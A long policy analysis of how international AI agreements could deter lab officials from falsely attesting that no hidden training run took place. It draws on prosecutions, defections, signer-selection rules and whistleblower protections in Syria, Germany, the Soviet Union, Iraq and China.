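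Basson is a cardiologist, so the medical profession could also punish him, and a professional body can end a career without a criminal conviction. Its regulator found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013 for acts such as supplying cyanide capsules to soldiers. In 2019 a court set the proceedings aside because two members of the panel should have stepped down. He was still seeing patients in 2021, eight years after the finding.

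South Africa's nuclear staff had less to fear from a later government. The apartheid government built six bombs and dismantled them before it gave up power, and the new government did not prosecute anyone for building them. Many of the staff lost their jobs, and in 1994 a group of 16 threatened to reveal secrets unless they received more money. The courts later convicted Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer whose company had supplied the apartheid programme, but the charges concerned equipment for Libya's bomb project, and he received a suspended sentence.

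After Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programmes in December 2003, American and British officials helped find civilian work for the scientists, and Matouq went on to other senior posts. Gaddafi fell in 2011, and the new authorities soon reported chemical shells that he had kept hidden. A Tripoli court tried 37 former officials for suppressing the 2011 uprising and sentenced nine of them to death in 2015, but the hidden shells are not known to have led to any trial. Libya also barred many former officials from public office for a time. The ban would have applied to Matouq whether or not he had lied about centrifuges.

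### Syria since December 2024

Syria has gone furthest in detaining weapons staff. Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. By May 2026 the new authorities were holding 18 people, including technical officials, on suspicion of involvement in his chemical weapons programme, Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters. At least four were already on European, British or American sanctions lists, according to al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026).

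Ahmad Habib Ali is the closest of them to a lab employee. Syria's interior ministry announced the colonel's arrest on 15 July 2026. It said he had run Unit 417 of the country's weapons research centre, where he supervised the production of about 20 sarin bombs that were later dropped on Syrian towns. *Syria’s Interior Ministry arrests former regime official over sarin weapons program* (Jairoudieh, 2026) reported that investigators would refer the case to the courts after documenting his alleged crimes.

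The trials so far concern violence against Syrians. On 11 August a Damascus court sentenced Assad, his brother Maher and six others to death for crimes including murder and torture. Only one of the eight, the former security chief Atef Najib, was in the courtroom. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that officials hope to hold 500 trials over five years, but that monitors thought Najib's nine-hearing case was rushed. The same court held 19 hearings in one day in October, according to *Damascus Court continues trials of three defendants in transitional justice cases* (Alsaidi, 2026). On 1 December it heard the case of two more former officials, whom prosecutors accuse of killing children and shelling the city of Deir Ezzor (Hammoud, 2026, *Damascus court holds trial session for two deposed regime officials*).

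If prosecutors try Ali, they will probably have to connect him to particular attacks. The Jerusalem Post's *Syria arrests former officer on suspicion of overseeing sarin bomb production* listed murder and taking part in the use of prohibited weapons among the possible charges. Making the weapons may not be enough. Abdulghany, who directs the Syrian Network for Human Rights, explained in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that possessing them breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention and makes the state responsible, but doesn't directly make an individual guilty under the Rome Statute. He thinks courts could still treat years of concealment as evidence of criminal intent where the weapons were eventually used. But he argued in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (2026) that prosecutors should bring chemical weapons charges only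 if they can identify a specific incident and have evidence.

A hidden training run has no equivalent of a gassed town unless the model goes on to cause a disaster.

### What reunified Germany punished

East Germany is the strongest example of a later government punishing people for what their state had ordered. Its border guards had orders to stop people escaping to the West, by shooting them if necessary. After reunification in 1990, Berlin prosecutors charged 246 people over deaths at the border, and the courts convicted 132 of them: 80 guards, 42 senior officers and ten members of the political leadership. Most of the guards received suspended sentences, but the leaders received harsher ones. Heinz Kessler, the former defence minister, was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison, his deputy Fritz Streletz to five and a half, and Egon Krenz, the country's last communist leader, to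 six and a half.

The three leaders complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their acts had been legal in East Germany. The court unanimously rejected this argument in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). East Germany's constitution and statutes protected human life and allowed deadly force only within limits, and the country had ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The secret practice at the border contradicted these commitments, and the leaders could not use a gap between law and practice that they had created as a defence. A guard who had shot a swimmer in 1972, when he was 20, lost a companion case by 14 votes to 3. The dissenters had some sympathy for a conscript who could hardly have known better.

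A sceptic could set these cases aside because they concern killing. Two less famous groups of German cases are closer to a false attestation, but they support opposite conclusions.

In May 1989 East German officials falsified local election results because the party leadership expected a near-unanimous vote. Reunified Germany prosecuted some of them, even though nobody had died. Wolfgang Berghofer, the mayor of Dresden, received a one-year suspended sentence and a fine. Hans Modrow, the regional party chief and later prime minister, eventually received a nine-month suspended sentence. The officials had put false numbers into an official record because their superiors wanted them to, which is almost exactly what the safety chief does. The courts could convict the officials because election fraud was a crime under East Germany's own penal code.

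The other cases concern spies. In 1993 a court sentenced Markus Wolf, who had run East Germany's foreign intelligence service, to six years for treason. Two years later the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany generally could not punish East Germans for spying on the West if they had worked only from East German soil, and Wolf's conviction was overturned. He later received a suspended sentence for kidnappings. The ruling protected him from the treason charge even though West Germany had taken over his country, tried him in its own courts and had good reason to resent him. Wolf's spying had been lawful where he did it and directed at a rival state, and the safety chief could argue the same about a lie told to a rival.

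Whether the chief's case resembles Berghofer's or Wolf's depends on the home state's law at the time of signing. If the agreement required every party to criminalize false attestation, and the home state had passed that law for appearance's sake, a successor government could prosecute the chief under the old government's own statute. Even then, a sentence like Berghofer's would be only a mild deterrent.

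### Why weapons work mostly went unpunished

A later government is more likely to prosecute the killing of civilians than weapons work that broke a treaty. Victims' relatives press for trials for decades, and a government that came to power by promising justice has to answer them. Few voters will ever demand a trial for building centrifuges. Weapons work was also usually legal under domestic law, and often compulsory, whereas murder was already a crime.

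New governments also need the scientists' help, and experts whom prosecutors threaten with prison have a reason to stop talking. Syria's new government inherited a chemical weapons declaration that Assad had falsified, and had to tell the OPCW that it lacked the knowledge to say what was missing, as al-bab noted. The OPCW has been interviewing former weapons experts, and more than 100 further sites may have been involved in the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. In November 2026 the Syrian mission in The Hague was still discussing how to rebuild the technical capacity to deal with what was left (Hadawe 2026, *Syria discusses addressing ousted regime's chemical weapons legacy at OPCW event*).

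A new government might want even more from the staff of a hidden training run, because it would inherit the model along with the people who know how to operate it, and it might prefer to keep both. South Africa had dismantled its bombs before Nelson Mandela took office, so his government never had to decide whether to give them up. A government that inherits a model far ahead of its rivals' could decide to keep it secret, and would then have the same interest in the chief's silence as the government it replaced.

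On the other hand, exposing a predecessor's cheating can bring rewards from abroad. Abdulghany thinks Syria is being open about chemical weapons to present itself as a responsible partner, in the hope of getting sanctions eased and reconstruction funded. But Syria can earn that goodwill by handing over documents and munitions, without convicting any chemists.

Prosecutors also need evidence. Syria's security services kept meticulous records, many of which survived, but South Africa's outgoing government shredded most of its nuclear documents in 1993. The attestations would be harder to destroy because other governments would have copies, but they wouldn't prove what the chief knew.

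### Retroactivity, time limits and amnesties

Three legal obstacles can stop a later government that is willing to prosecute. One is the ban on retroactive punishment, which means that an act must have been a crime when the person did it. International law makes an exception for acts that were already international crimes, even if domestic law didn't mention them. Syria relies heavily on this exception because its penal code covers murder and unlawful detention but not crimes against humanity, war crimes or command responsibility, as the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre explained. Its interim constitution lifts the ban for international crimes, but only for officials of the former regime, a limit that Just Security's *Syria's Accountability Gap* objected to.

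A false attestation isn't an international crime, so the exception would not cover it. A government planning a hidden run could also repeal the domestic offence first. Repealing it openly would warn the rival, and repealing it by secret decree might not work, judging by the reasoning in *Streletz*.

Time limits on prosecution can protect a signer whose government lasts long enough. In the United States, the general limit for federal crimes is five years. Syria has limits for ordinary crimes but not for international ones, according to Just Security, and the Damascus court ruled in August that neither time limits nor amnesties covered the international crimes in Najib's case (Hadawe (2026), in *Damascus court sentences Bashar, Maher al-Assad, and Atef Najib to death*). For ordinary crimes that East Germany had left unpunished for political reasons, a 1993 German law excluded the whole period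 of communist rule, from 1949 to 1990, from the time limit. An AI agreement could copy this by starting the limit for a false attestation only when the government that ordered it has gone.

New governments often grant an amnesty, a promise not to prosecute, to persuade the old government to leave peacefully. Human Rights Watch maintains that international law forbids amnesties for grave international crimes, but states have often granted them anyway, and signing a false compliance form is far less serious than those crimes. South Africa granted amnesty individually, to people who had acted for political reasons and made a full disclosure. More than 7,000 applied and 849 received it. Basson did not apply, and he was acquitted at trial, which probably did not encourage others to confess.

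### How much the risk adds

If the home government has a 2% chance of falling each year, its chance of falling within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If the next government prosecutes one signer in 20, the chief's risk of prosecution over the decade is 0.18 × 0.05, or about 0.9%. The 2% and the one in 20 are assumptions. A 2% yearly risk implies that a government lasts 50 years on average, slightly less than the Assad family's rule in Syria.

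The 5% is probably too high. Investigators in reunified Germany opened cases against roughly 100,000 people over East German state crimes. They charged about 1,700 and the courts convicted about 750, according to the legal scholars Klaus Marxen, Gerhard Werle and Petra Schäfter. Fewer than 50 of those convicted received prison sentences that weren't suspended, even though Germany had stable courts, plenty of money and no need for the defendants' expertise.

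If prosecution always led to a ten-year sentence starting in the year the government fell, discounted by the same factor of 0.9 a year as in the earlier example, the expected penalty would be about 20 days in prison. Including every year beyond the first ten raises it only to 28 days, because distant years count for little. With a five-year time limit, it drops to 13 days.

The chief already faced a foreign penalty equivalent to 131 days and a penalty of 548 days for refusing to sign. The chance of prosecution by the next government adds another 20 days, which makes almost no difference. If that government were certain to prosecute every signer, it would add 398 days, and the two threats together would still be slightly smaller than the penalty for refusing.

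The chief could also be detained without trial, as Taha and Ammash were. A 30% chance of two and a half years' detention after the government fell would add about 30 days to the chief's expected penalty. But al-Saadi's detention suggests that an honest chief might face much the same risk.

If the government is weak, with a 10% chance of falling each year, the expected penalty from prosecution is 76 days instead of 20. Refusal also becomes less harmful to a chief, who could expect the next government to release them from detention. Fear of prosecution by a later government therefore deters violations best when the current government looks close to collapse, but such a government is unlikely to be one of the leading powers in AI.

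Elections replace governments much more often than revolutions do, so the 2% figure is wrong for a democracy. Deterrence is then limited mainly by the chance that a new government would prosecute. President Obama took office in 2009 opposed to the CIA's use of torture under President Bush, but said that officers who had relied in good faith on the Justice Department's legal advice would not face prosecution. The department closed its last two investigations in 2012 without charges. An American safety chief with a similar legal memo could reasonably expect the same treatment, or could ask the outgoing president for a pardon.

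### Whether fear of trials keeps officials loyal

One objection to strengthening a later government's threat to prosecute is that people who expect a trial if the current government falls have a reason to help keep it in power.

Research on leaders supports this. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric compared leaders responsible for mass atrocities with other leaders who were losing power. Before Pinochet's arrest in 1998, both groups were about equally likely to go into exile. Afterwards, those responsible for atrocities were about six times less likely to do so, presumably because exile no longer looked safe. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that personal dictatorships were less likely to give way to democracy when neighbouring countries held human rights trials. They did not find this pattern where a ruling party or army could expect to protect its members afterwards. Both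 findings are correlations, and the way dictators left office was also changing in other respects around 1998.

A safety chief can't decide whether the government steps down, but can decide whether to keep a secret, warn the security service about a wavering colleague, or sign the next form. When the first form arrives, a threat equivalent to 20 days in prison is too weak to deter the chief from lying or to bind the chief to the government. Five years later, the chief may have signed 20 false forms, and if the government is by then in trouble, a trial is no longer a remote possibility. Refusing the next form would do nothing about the first 20. The threat therefore becomes strong only after the chief has lied, when all it can do is give the chief a reason to help the government stay in power. Officials who wanted loyal staff might even welcome a harsh penalty for this reason.

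An agreement could weaken that hold by promising leniency in advance. For example, a signer who gave the international agency a full account within 90 days of a change of government could avoid prison, much as South Africans could get amnesty by disclosing what they had done. The promise would remove most of a 20-day penalty that was deterring almost nobody. In return, the other parties might learn where the chips were, who had ordered the run and what had happened to the model.

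## How a state can choose signers whom foreign penalties do not reach

The calculations so far have followed one safety chief, but a government that orders a hidden run can also choose who holds that job. Foreign penalties therefore have to deter the least deterrable person it can appoint, which is much harder than deterring a typical safety chief.

### The size of the pool

Suppose negotiators made foreign penalties so much stronger than in the earlier example that nine in ten qualified people would refuse to sign a false form, whatever the home state threatened. The tenth is indifferent to those penalties, perhaps because they never travel or are proud of the run. If a share p of qualified people are indifferent and the government has n candidates, the chance that at least one candidate is indifferent is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1 and 20 candidates, the chance is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

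| Share who are indifferent | 5 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

Stronger penalties only slowly reduce the chance that a state can find a signer who is indifferent to them. To push that chance below 10% with 20 candidates, the penalties would have to leave no more than about one qualified person in 190 indifferent. Cutting the pool from 20 candidates to five lowers the chance about as much as cutting the indifferent share to a quarter of its original size, and a treaty can shrink the pool by specifying who may sign.

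The formula treats the candidates as independent, but colleagues at one lab may not be. If all 20 thought alike, the chance would be only 10%. The formula also doesn't account for whether the government can identify the indifferent candidate. However, the government can recruit from outside the lab. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of people worldwide relevant to frontier AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands. A country with 3,000 of them would have about three indifferent people even if only one in a thousand were indifferent.

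Requiring several signatures makes it harder for a state to find enough indifferent signers. The same paper describes attestations from five or more employees in different divisions. The chance of finding five indifferent signers would be 4% if they all had to come from one pool of 20, 52% if each division had its own pool of 20, and about 1% if each division had only five candidates. Yet the paper describes such attestations as ineffective against a highly competent adversary. That seems right, because a government can cheat in ways that don't require five people to lie.

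### Ways around a reluctant signer

The crudest method is to dismiss a chief who refuses to sign and promote someone who will. A government that planned ahead would give the post to a loyalist before the run began, to avoid a refusal.

Iran selects people for loyalty on a large scale. Its roughly 440 civilian universities admit students mainly on exam results, but another 20 belong to the military or the security services. According to the Hoover Institution's *Iran's S&T Ecosystem* (2025), those 20 screen staff and students for ideology before admission and monitor them afterwards, and the people who get in often share the state's views. Some may only be pretending. Selecting for loyalty reduces the talent available. The civilian universities have a larger and often better pool, so defence projects recruit there too. A government would face the same problem if it chose all the engineers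 on a hidden run for loyalty, but much less so if it chose only the signer that way, because signing a one-sentence form takes no talent.

A government may not need to replace someone who is reluctant. Biopreparat was a Soviet state pharmaceutical agency whose main function was to develop and produce biological weapons, in breach of the 1972 convention that banned them. Ken Alibek joined it in 1975 as a newly qualified army doctor. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes how he decided to leave after about four months and had his father, a wounded war veteran, write to the defence minister. The minister replied that the country could not spare his son. Alibek felt trapped, then flattered, and by 1988 he was the agency's first deputy chief. This is one man's account of himself, written after he defected, but it suggests that praise and career advancement can secure a reluctant person's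 cooperation as a threat would.

A state can also appoint a signer who knows too little to lie, so that the penalty for lying does not apply. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions on biological warfare. They did know about the work in their own laboratories, but the state gave them an excuse for it. A KGB officer told Alibek that a treaty prohibited biological weapons and that the Americans were lying about obeying it. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed had received similar briefings. A safety chief who believed that the rival was also cheating would find it easier to sign a false attestation.

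Keeping a signer ignorant is hard, though. Biopreparat's scientists learned some of what they weren't supposed to know from talking with military colleagues at work or while relaxing. A safety chief could find out the same way, or by noticing that half of the safety team was missing.

The government can also leave the chief both informed and honest. If the army does the training in its own data centre, the chief can truthfully state that the lab did none. The Soviet biological weapons programme had this structure. Biopreparat was partly a disguise, and Alibek carried two identity cards, one of which identified him as a civilian. But the Defence Ministry also had its own laboratories, which Zilinskas, in a separate article, calls the larger and more important part of the programme. They may have had fewer staff, since the Federation of American Scientists estimates that about 10,000 people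 worked in the ministry's laboratories and 25,000 to 32,000 in the rest of the network. Almost everything outsiders know about the programme comes from Biopreparat's former staff. Truthful attestations from all of Biopreparat's directors would still have left out the ministry's laboratories.

Finally, the government can make it a crime for signers to tell the truth. At Alibek's first posting, recruits signed a pledge never to reveal what they did there. The United States has strong laws of this kind. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons by default, a doctrine known as "born secret", and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of sensitive patent applications. *Verifying Restrictions* cites both laws as precedents for keeping dangerous AI research from spreading. An AI agreement might therefore encourage secrecy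 laws that a cheating government would use against its signers.

A secrecy law makes it riskier to refuse to sign and stops a dismissed chief from explaining the dismissal. The agreement could require every party to exempt disclosures to the international agency from such laws. A government hiding a run would ignore the exemption at home, so the exemption would mostly protect signers who had already reached another country.

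### Rules on who may sign

An agreement could make each lab name its signer and deputies well before any form was due. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a similar right to demand names. On 12 December 2002 their chief, Hans Blix, asked General Amir al-Saadi for a list of people who had worked on Iraq's weapons programmes, and 16 days later the IAEA (2002) announced that the list had arrived, with more than 500 names.

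Iraq's list had large gaps. Blix (2003) reported in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* that Iraq had named some 400 people from its chemical, biological and missile programmes, while earlier inspectors had interviewed or read about more than 3,500. The nuclear list was more complete. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes an assessment that an updated list of 430 technical staff included most of the essential people.

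Blix could see what was missing only because inspectors had worked in Iraq for most of the 1990s. An AI agency would start without records from earlier inspections, but AI researchers leave more public traces than weapons scientists do. Baker and colleagues suggest checking people's publications and social media, and testing whether they know what their supposed job requires. Those checks would probably expose an impostor, but they wouldn't expose a qualified loyalist whom the government had appointed before the list was due.

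The agreement could also require notice whenever a lab changed its signer, and a private interview with the departing signer. Iraq's experience suggests that such interviews should not be voluntary. By late January 2003, Blix's team had asked 11 people to talk in private, and all of them would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. By 7 March, 10 out of 38 had accepted the UN's terms, according to a CNN transcript (2003). Only two of the 17 people the IAEA interviewed about the nuclear programme agreed to be alone and untaped, although most of the interviews were still useful.

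Blix thought the interviewees might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. Their refusals were also poor evidence of guilt, since Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles.

If every departing signer had to be interviewed, nobody would look disloyal for going. Baker and colleagues propose making visits to the inspectors equally long for everyone, so that a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews in neutral settings with guarantees of safety, and Blix planned to ask for interviews outside Iraq. A government could still defeat all these precautions by letting the chief travel and keeping the chief's family at home.

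To stop governments from appointing ignorant signers, the agreement could set a minimum seniority, give the signer access to the records of all the lab's chips, and require the signer to state that they have checked them. Someone that senior would probably hear about a large run anyway, because many people work on one. Baker and colleagues counted the credited contributors to three models from 2023 and 2024 and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. But the developers defined contributors differently, and Baker and colleagues expect the number of people needed to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. The government could also give the signer forged records, and no penalty could deter a signer from making a false statement they believe is true.

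To cover state laboratories, the agreement could attach the duty to computers instead of companies and require a signer for every cluster above a certain size, whoever owns it. An army data centre would then need a signer, probably an officer who rarely visits rival countries and has a strong claim to functional immunity. Foreign penalties would therefore barely matter to that officer.

The rule also can't reach undeclared clusters, and *Verifying Restrictions* considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. The convention lets any party request an inspection of any place under another party's control, but no state has ever used that right. Russia's military laboratories show how long a site can stay closed. The Federation of American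 Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two historians of the programme as saying that outsiders don't know what has happened in three Defence Ministry facilities since 1992.

The agreement might instead require at least one signer with a career abroad, who would have much more to lose from a travel ban. But in Iran, some civilian academics work on military projects and represent them internationally, so foreign ties don't keep people out of secret work. Sanctions may also harm their careers less than one would expect. The Hoover Institution counted 5,153 publications with both Iranian and American authors in 2024, up from 2,051 in 2015, and some papers from that decade were by Iranians on American sanctions lists.

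A more basic difficulty with choosing signers who have careers abroad is that a government planning a hidden run will be reluctant to confide in people who could easily find work in another country. The signers who most fear foreign penalties are therefore likely to know less about the run than other signers do.

Drawing signers by lot would more directly limit the government's ability to choose them. Each lab would list 20 qualified people, and the agency would pick one of them shortly before each form was due. If two of the 20 were indifferent to foreign penalties, the government would have a 10% chance of getting one of them, and a 1% chance of doing so twice in a row. To be certain of getting such a signer, it would have to replace the other 18. It could still threaten whoever the agency picked, so the lottery works only if foreign penalties outweigh the threats at home for most people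 on the list.

### What a forced replacement costs

A determined government could get around all of these rules, most easily by moving the run to a secret site. But it would have to build or divert a data centre, and Baker and colleagues list construction crews, chip suppliers and maintenance staff among the people who would then know something about it. Keeping the run at the lab and changing the signer avoids those problems but creates others.

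The number of people the government has to try depends on how well it can judge in advance who will sign. If it can find out only by asking, and one person in ten is willing, it should expect about nine refusals before the first acceptance. At two months per appointment, those refusals would take a year and a half. If loyalty screening raised the willing share to one in two, the government should expect only one refusal.

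The agreement could slow each change of signer by requiring 60 days' notice. It could also require the outgoing signer to sign for the weeks already served. Without this second rule, a government could remove a reluctant chief the day before a form was due and have a newcomer answer for a quarter they had not seen. The rule would require the government to get the removed chief's signature or explain why it was missing.

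How much expertise a lab loses by replacing a signer depends on whose signature the agreement requires. A lab can dismiss its safety chief without slowing a training run, and doing so might speed it up. It would be much harder to manage without the engineer who keeps thousands of chips working together. The agreement should therefore also require a signature from whoever holds that engineer's job. Otherwise the lab could keep the engineer and have someone else sign.

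Everyone who refuses to sign also leaves knowing the secret. The government has to watch them, imprison them or keep them content for as long as the run must stay hidden. The rival already knows their names because they were on the list. The Soviet authorities dealt with this partly by not letting people leave, and nobody in Alibek's training group left the programme. Alibek resigned in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, fled to the United States with his family, and gave American officials their first comprehensive account of Biopreparat's work.

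## Whether an officer can refuse and leave

Unlike Alibek, the safety chief has to choose while the government that gave the orders is still in power. The chief could sign, resign without giving a reason, refuse openly, report the run to the international agency or flee the country.

| Choice | Likely cost under a government bound by courts | Likely cost under one that can detain relatives or forbid travel |
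|---|---|---|
| Sign | Guilt, and the foreign penalties | The same, with more forms to come |
| Resign quietly | Lost salary | Surveillance, a travel ban and questions about motive |
| Refuse openly | Dismissal, which the chief can challenge in court | Detention, or pressure on relatives |
| Report the run | Possible trial for breaking secrecy laws | Trial for treason, perhaps in secret |
| Flee | Loss of home and career | The same, and reprisals against anyone left behind |

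Two British cases illustrate the middle column. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she thought the invasion of Iraq was unlawful. She later worked at a think tank, and the public did not see her resignation letter for two years. Also in 2003, Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help spying on Security Council delegations. She lost her job and was charged under the Official Secrets Act, but prosecutors dropped the case in 2004.

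Reporting is riskier where courts are weaker. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed in 1992 that his country had developed a new class of nerve agents. The authorities jailed him and tried him in a closed court for disclosing state secrets, but abandoned the case in 1994, and he later moved to the United States. Russia was unusually open in those years, so a chief who reported a violation there today might be treated worse.

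Quiet resignation is usually the cheapest way to avoid lying, but it does nothing to stop the run.

### What an exit is worth to the chief

In the earlier example, signing was as bad for the chief as 131 days in prison, and refusing was as bad as 548 days. The chief would refuse only if the lie itself felt as bad as another 417 days.

Suppose the chief could leave safely with their family and found each year of exile a tenth as bad as a year in prison. Twenty years of exile, discounted as before, would be as bad as about 320 days in prison. The chief would then leave if lying felt as bad as 189 days in prison, less than half the earlier threshold.

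That advantage is easily lost. If the government imposes ten years in jail on anyone it catches leaving, each percentage point of risk of being caught adds about 33 days to the expected loss from leaving, and above roughly 7% the chief would do better to stay and refuse. If a brother stays behind with a 50% chance of three years' detention, and the chief minds that as much as their own detention, the expected loss from leaving is 868 days. Exile may also be much worse than the example assumes, particularly for someone with elderly parents. An exit offer therefore has to include relatives and a safe way across the border, and the home state controls both.

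### Travel limits on AI researchers

China has tightened that control in 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. China already restricted nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and top executives of state-owned companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were also asking top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

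New border rules that took effect on 15 September let China stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator said the measures were not aimed at ordinary travellers.

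The restrictions then extended to families. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, relayed a Bloomberg report that spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. It is unclear whether the rule covers every restricted employee's family, but the list of people is expected to grow. The stated purpose is to stop technology from leaking abroad, though outsiders suspect the government also wants to prevent whole families from fleeing.

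The September rules are public law, but the evidence for approvals at private firms comes mostly from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, whose claims the other outlets repeat. No one has linked the restrictions to an AI agreement. Even so, a government with these powers would already have most of what it needed to stop a reluctant safety chief from leaving the country.

A government bound by courts can also make it hard for someone to leave. The United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, after he leaked secret surveillance documents, and he spent more than a month in a Moscow airport before Russia granted him temporary asylum.

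### Who would carry out the protection clauses

Several proposals for AI agreements try to make reporting and leaving safer. The fullest clauses are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* has nearly the same wording. Each party would have to:

- treat contract terms that forbid protected disclosures, including non-disclosure agreements, as void
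- prevent retaliation, including criminal charges, threats and restrictions on movement
- set up reporting channels that connect to a confidential international one, with the option of anonymity
- offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and help with secure transit.

The home state itself would have to provide much of the safety chief's protection. Its courts would have to disregard the gag clause, and its police would have to leave the chief alone. Other countries could offer asylum and issue a safe-conduct document, but the home state's border guards could ignore it.

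Under the 2025 agreement, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would judge whether a party had mistreated a whistleblower. The council could order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own hidden run. The version in If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority.

Confidentiality has a similar weakness. The 2025 agreement would protect whistleblowers' identities but also require the international technical body to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. The agreement does not explain how to reconcile these rules. Even with the name removed, a report containing facts that only six people knew could let the security service identify its author. The agreement should therefore explicitly exempt reports about a party's own conduct from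 the sharing rule.

Interviews raise the same problem, because a safety chief could hardly disclose a hidden run with an official from the home state listening. The agreement would let a researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* keeps that possibility. The corresponding clause in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX* leaves it out, and would have the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

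Baker and colleagues would hold their proposed staff visits in a building secured by the inspecting side near the developer's offices, because ordinary encrypted messaging wasn't designed for people who may be under video surveillance. A chief could speak freely there but would still have to leave the building. The Chinese astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife took refuge in the US embassy in Beijing in June 1989, and China let them go abroad only after about a year of negotiation.

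The clauses also protect only people who provide information about a violation. A chief who refuses to sign and says nothing more would be unprotected. An agreement that relied on attestations should protect that refusal too, since many people who are unwilling to lie are also unwilling to inform on their country.

### Iraqis who left and Iraqis who stayed

Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 with his brother and their wives, both daughters of Saddam Hussein. He probably fled because of a family feud rather than out of conscience.

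Iraq expected Kamel to talk after he left, so before he had told inspectors much, it admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. It also handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents stored at a chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons.

But he had no secure future in Jordan. Iraqi exiles distrusted him and his hosts lost interest. In February 1996 he accepted Saddam's promise of a pardon and went home with his brother. Members of their own clan killed both men three days later. Hosts who want to keep defectors alive have to offer them a life they are willing to stay for, as well as a refuge for the first few months.

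Seven years later, the Security Council tried to make leaving part of the inspection process. Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, let inspectors interview Iraqis inside or outside the country without Iraqi officials present, and help interviewees and their families leave. The inspectors had held no interviews abroad when they withdrew in March 2003, just before the invasion.

Time was short, and Blix did not want to take people out against their will. He said that his organisation was not a "defection agency". A scientist invited abroad with a spouse and children would still have left parents, brothers and cousins within Saddam's reach. Accepting would also have suggested that the scientist had something to reveal. The physicist Faleh Hassan told reporters in January 2003 that he had refused an inspector's offer to arrange for him to leave as an escort for his sick wife.

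The legal power to take scientists abroad was therefore not enough. The US Senate passed a bill to give visas to Iraqi weapons scientists, but it never became law, so even the country that most wanted these interviews had not decided where the scientists would live.

### Visas and salaries for Soviet scientists

The United States had already created such a programme for the former Soviet Union. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 provided up to 750 visas for people with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced fields, and waived the usual job offer requirement. The CIA Act of 1949 lets the United States admit up to 100 people a year, including defectors' immediate families, for reasons of national security or intelligence.

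An exit programme for signers could be just as small. If a country had ten labs, each with one signer and four deputies, only 50 people and their families would qualify. But the 1992 law is a poor test of whether such an offer would work against a hostile government, because the Soviet state no longer existed and its successors generally let scientists emigrate.

Most of the scientists stayed in their home countries, where foreign governments paid many of them to do civilian research. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994, with money from the United States, the European Union and Japan, and a similar centre followed in Ukraine. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were less likely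 to say so. The survey measured stated intentions, and the scientists who won grants may already have differed from the others.

The centres depended on the host government's consent, and Russia withdrew from the Moscow one in 2015. A government hiding a run would be unlikely to let foreigners pay a salary to the chief who had refused to deny it. But in a country where the chief could resign safely, a fund that replaced the salary would make up for most of what the chief would lose by resigning. The 2025 agreement cites the Moscow centre as a precedent for supporting researchers who lose their jobs because of a halt.

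### Whether refusing to lie makes someone a refugee

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, refugees must be outside their own country and have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. A chief who can't leave the country therefore can't qualify, however great the danger. Several of the countries Snowden asked for asylum replied that he had to be on their territory to apply.

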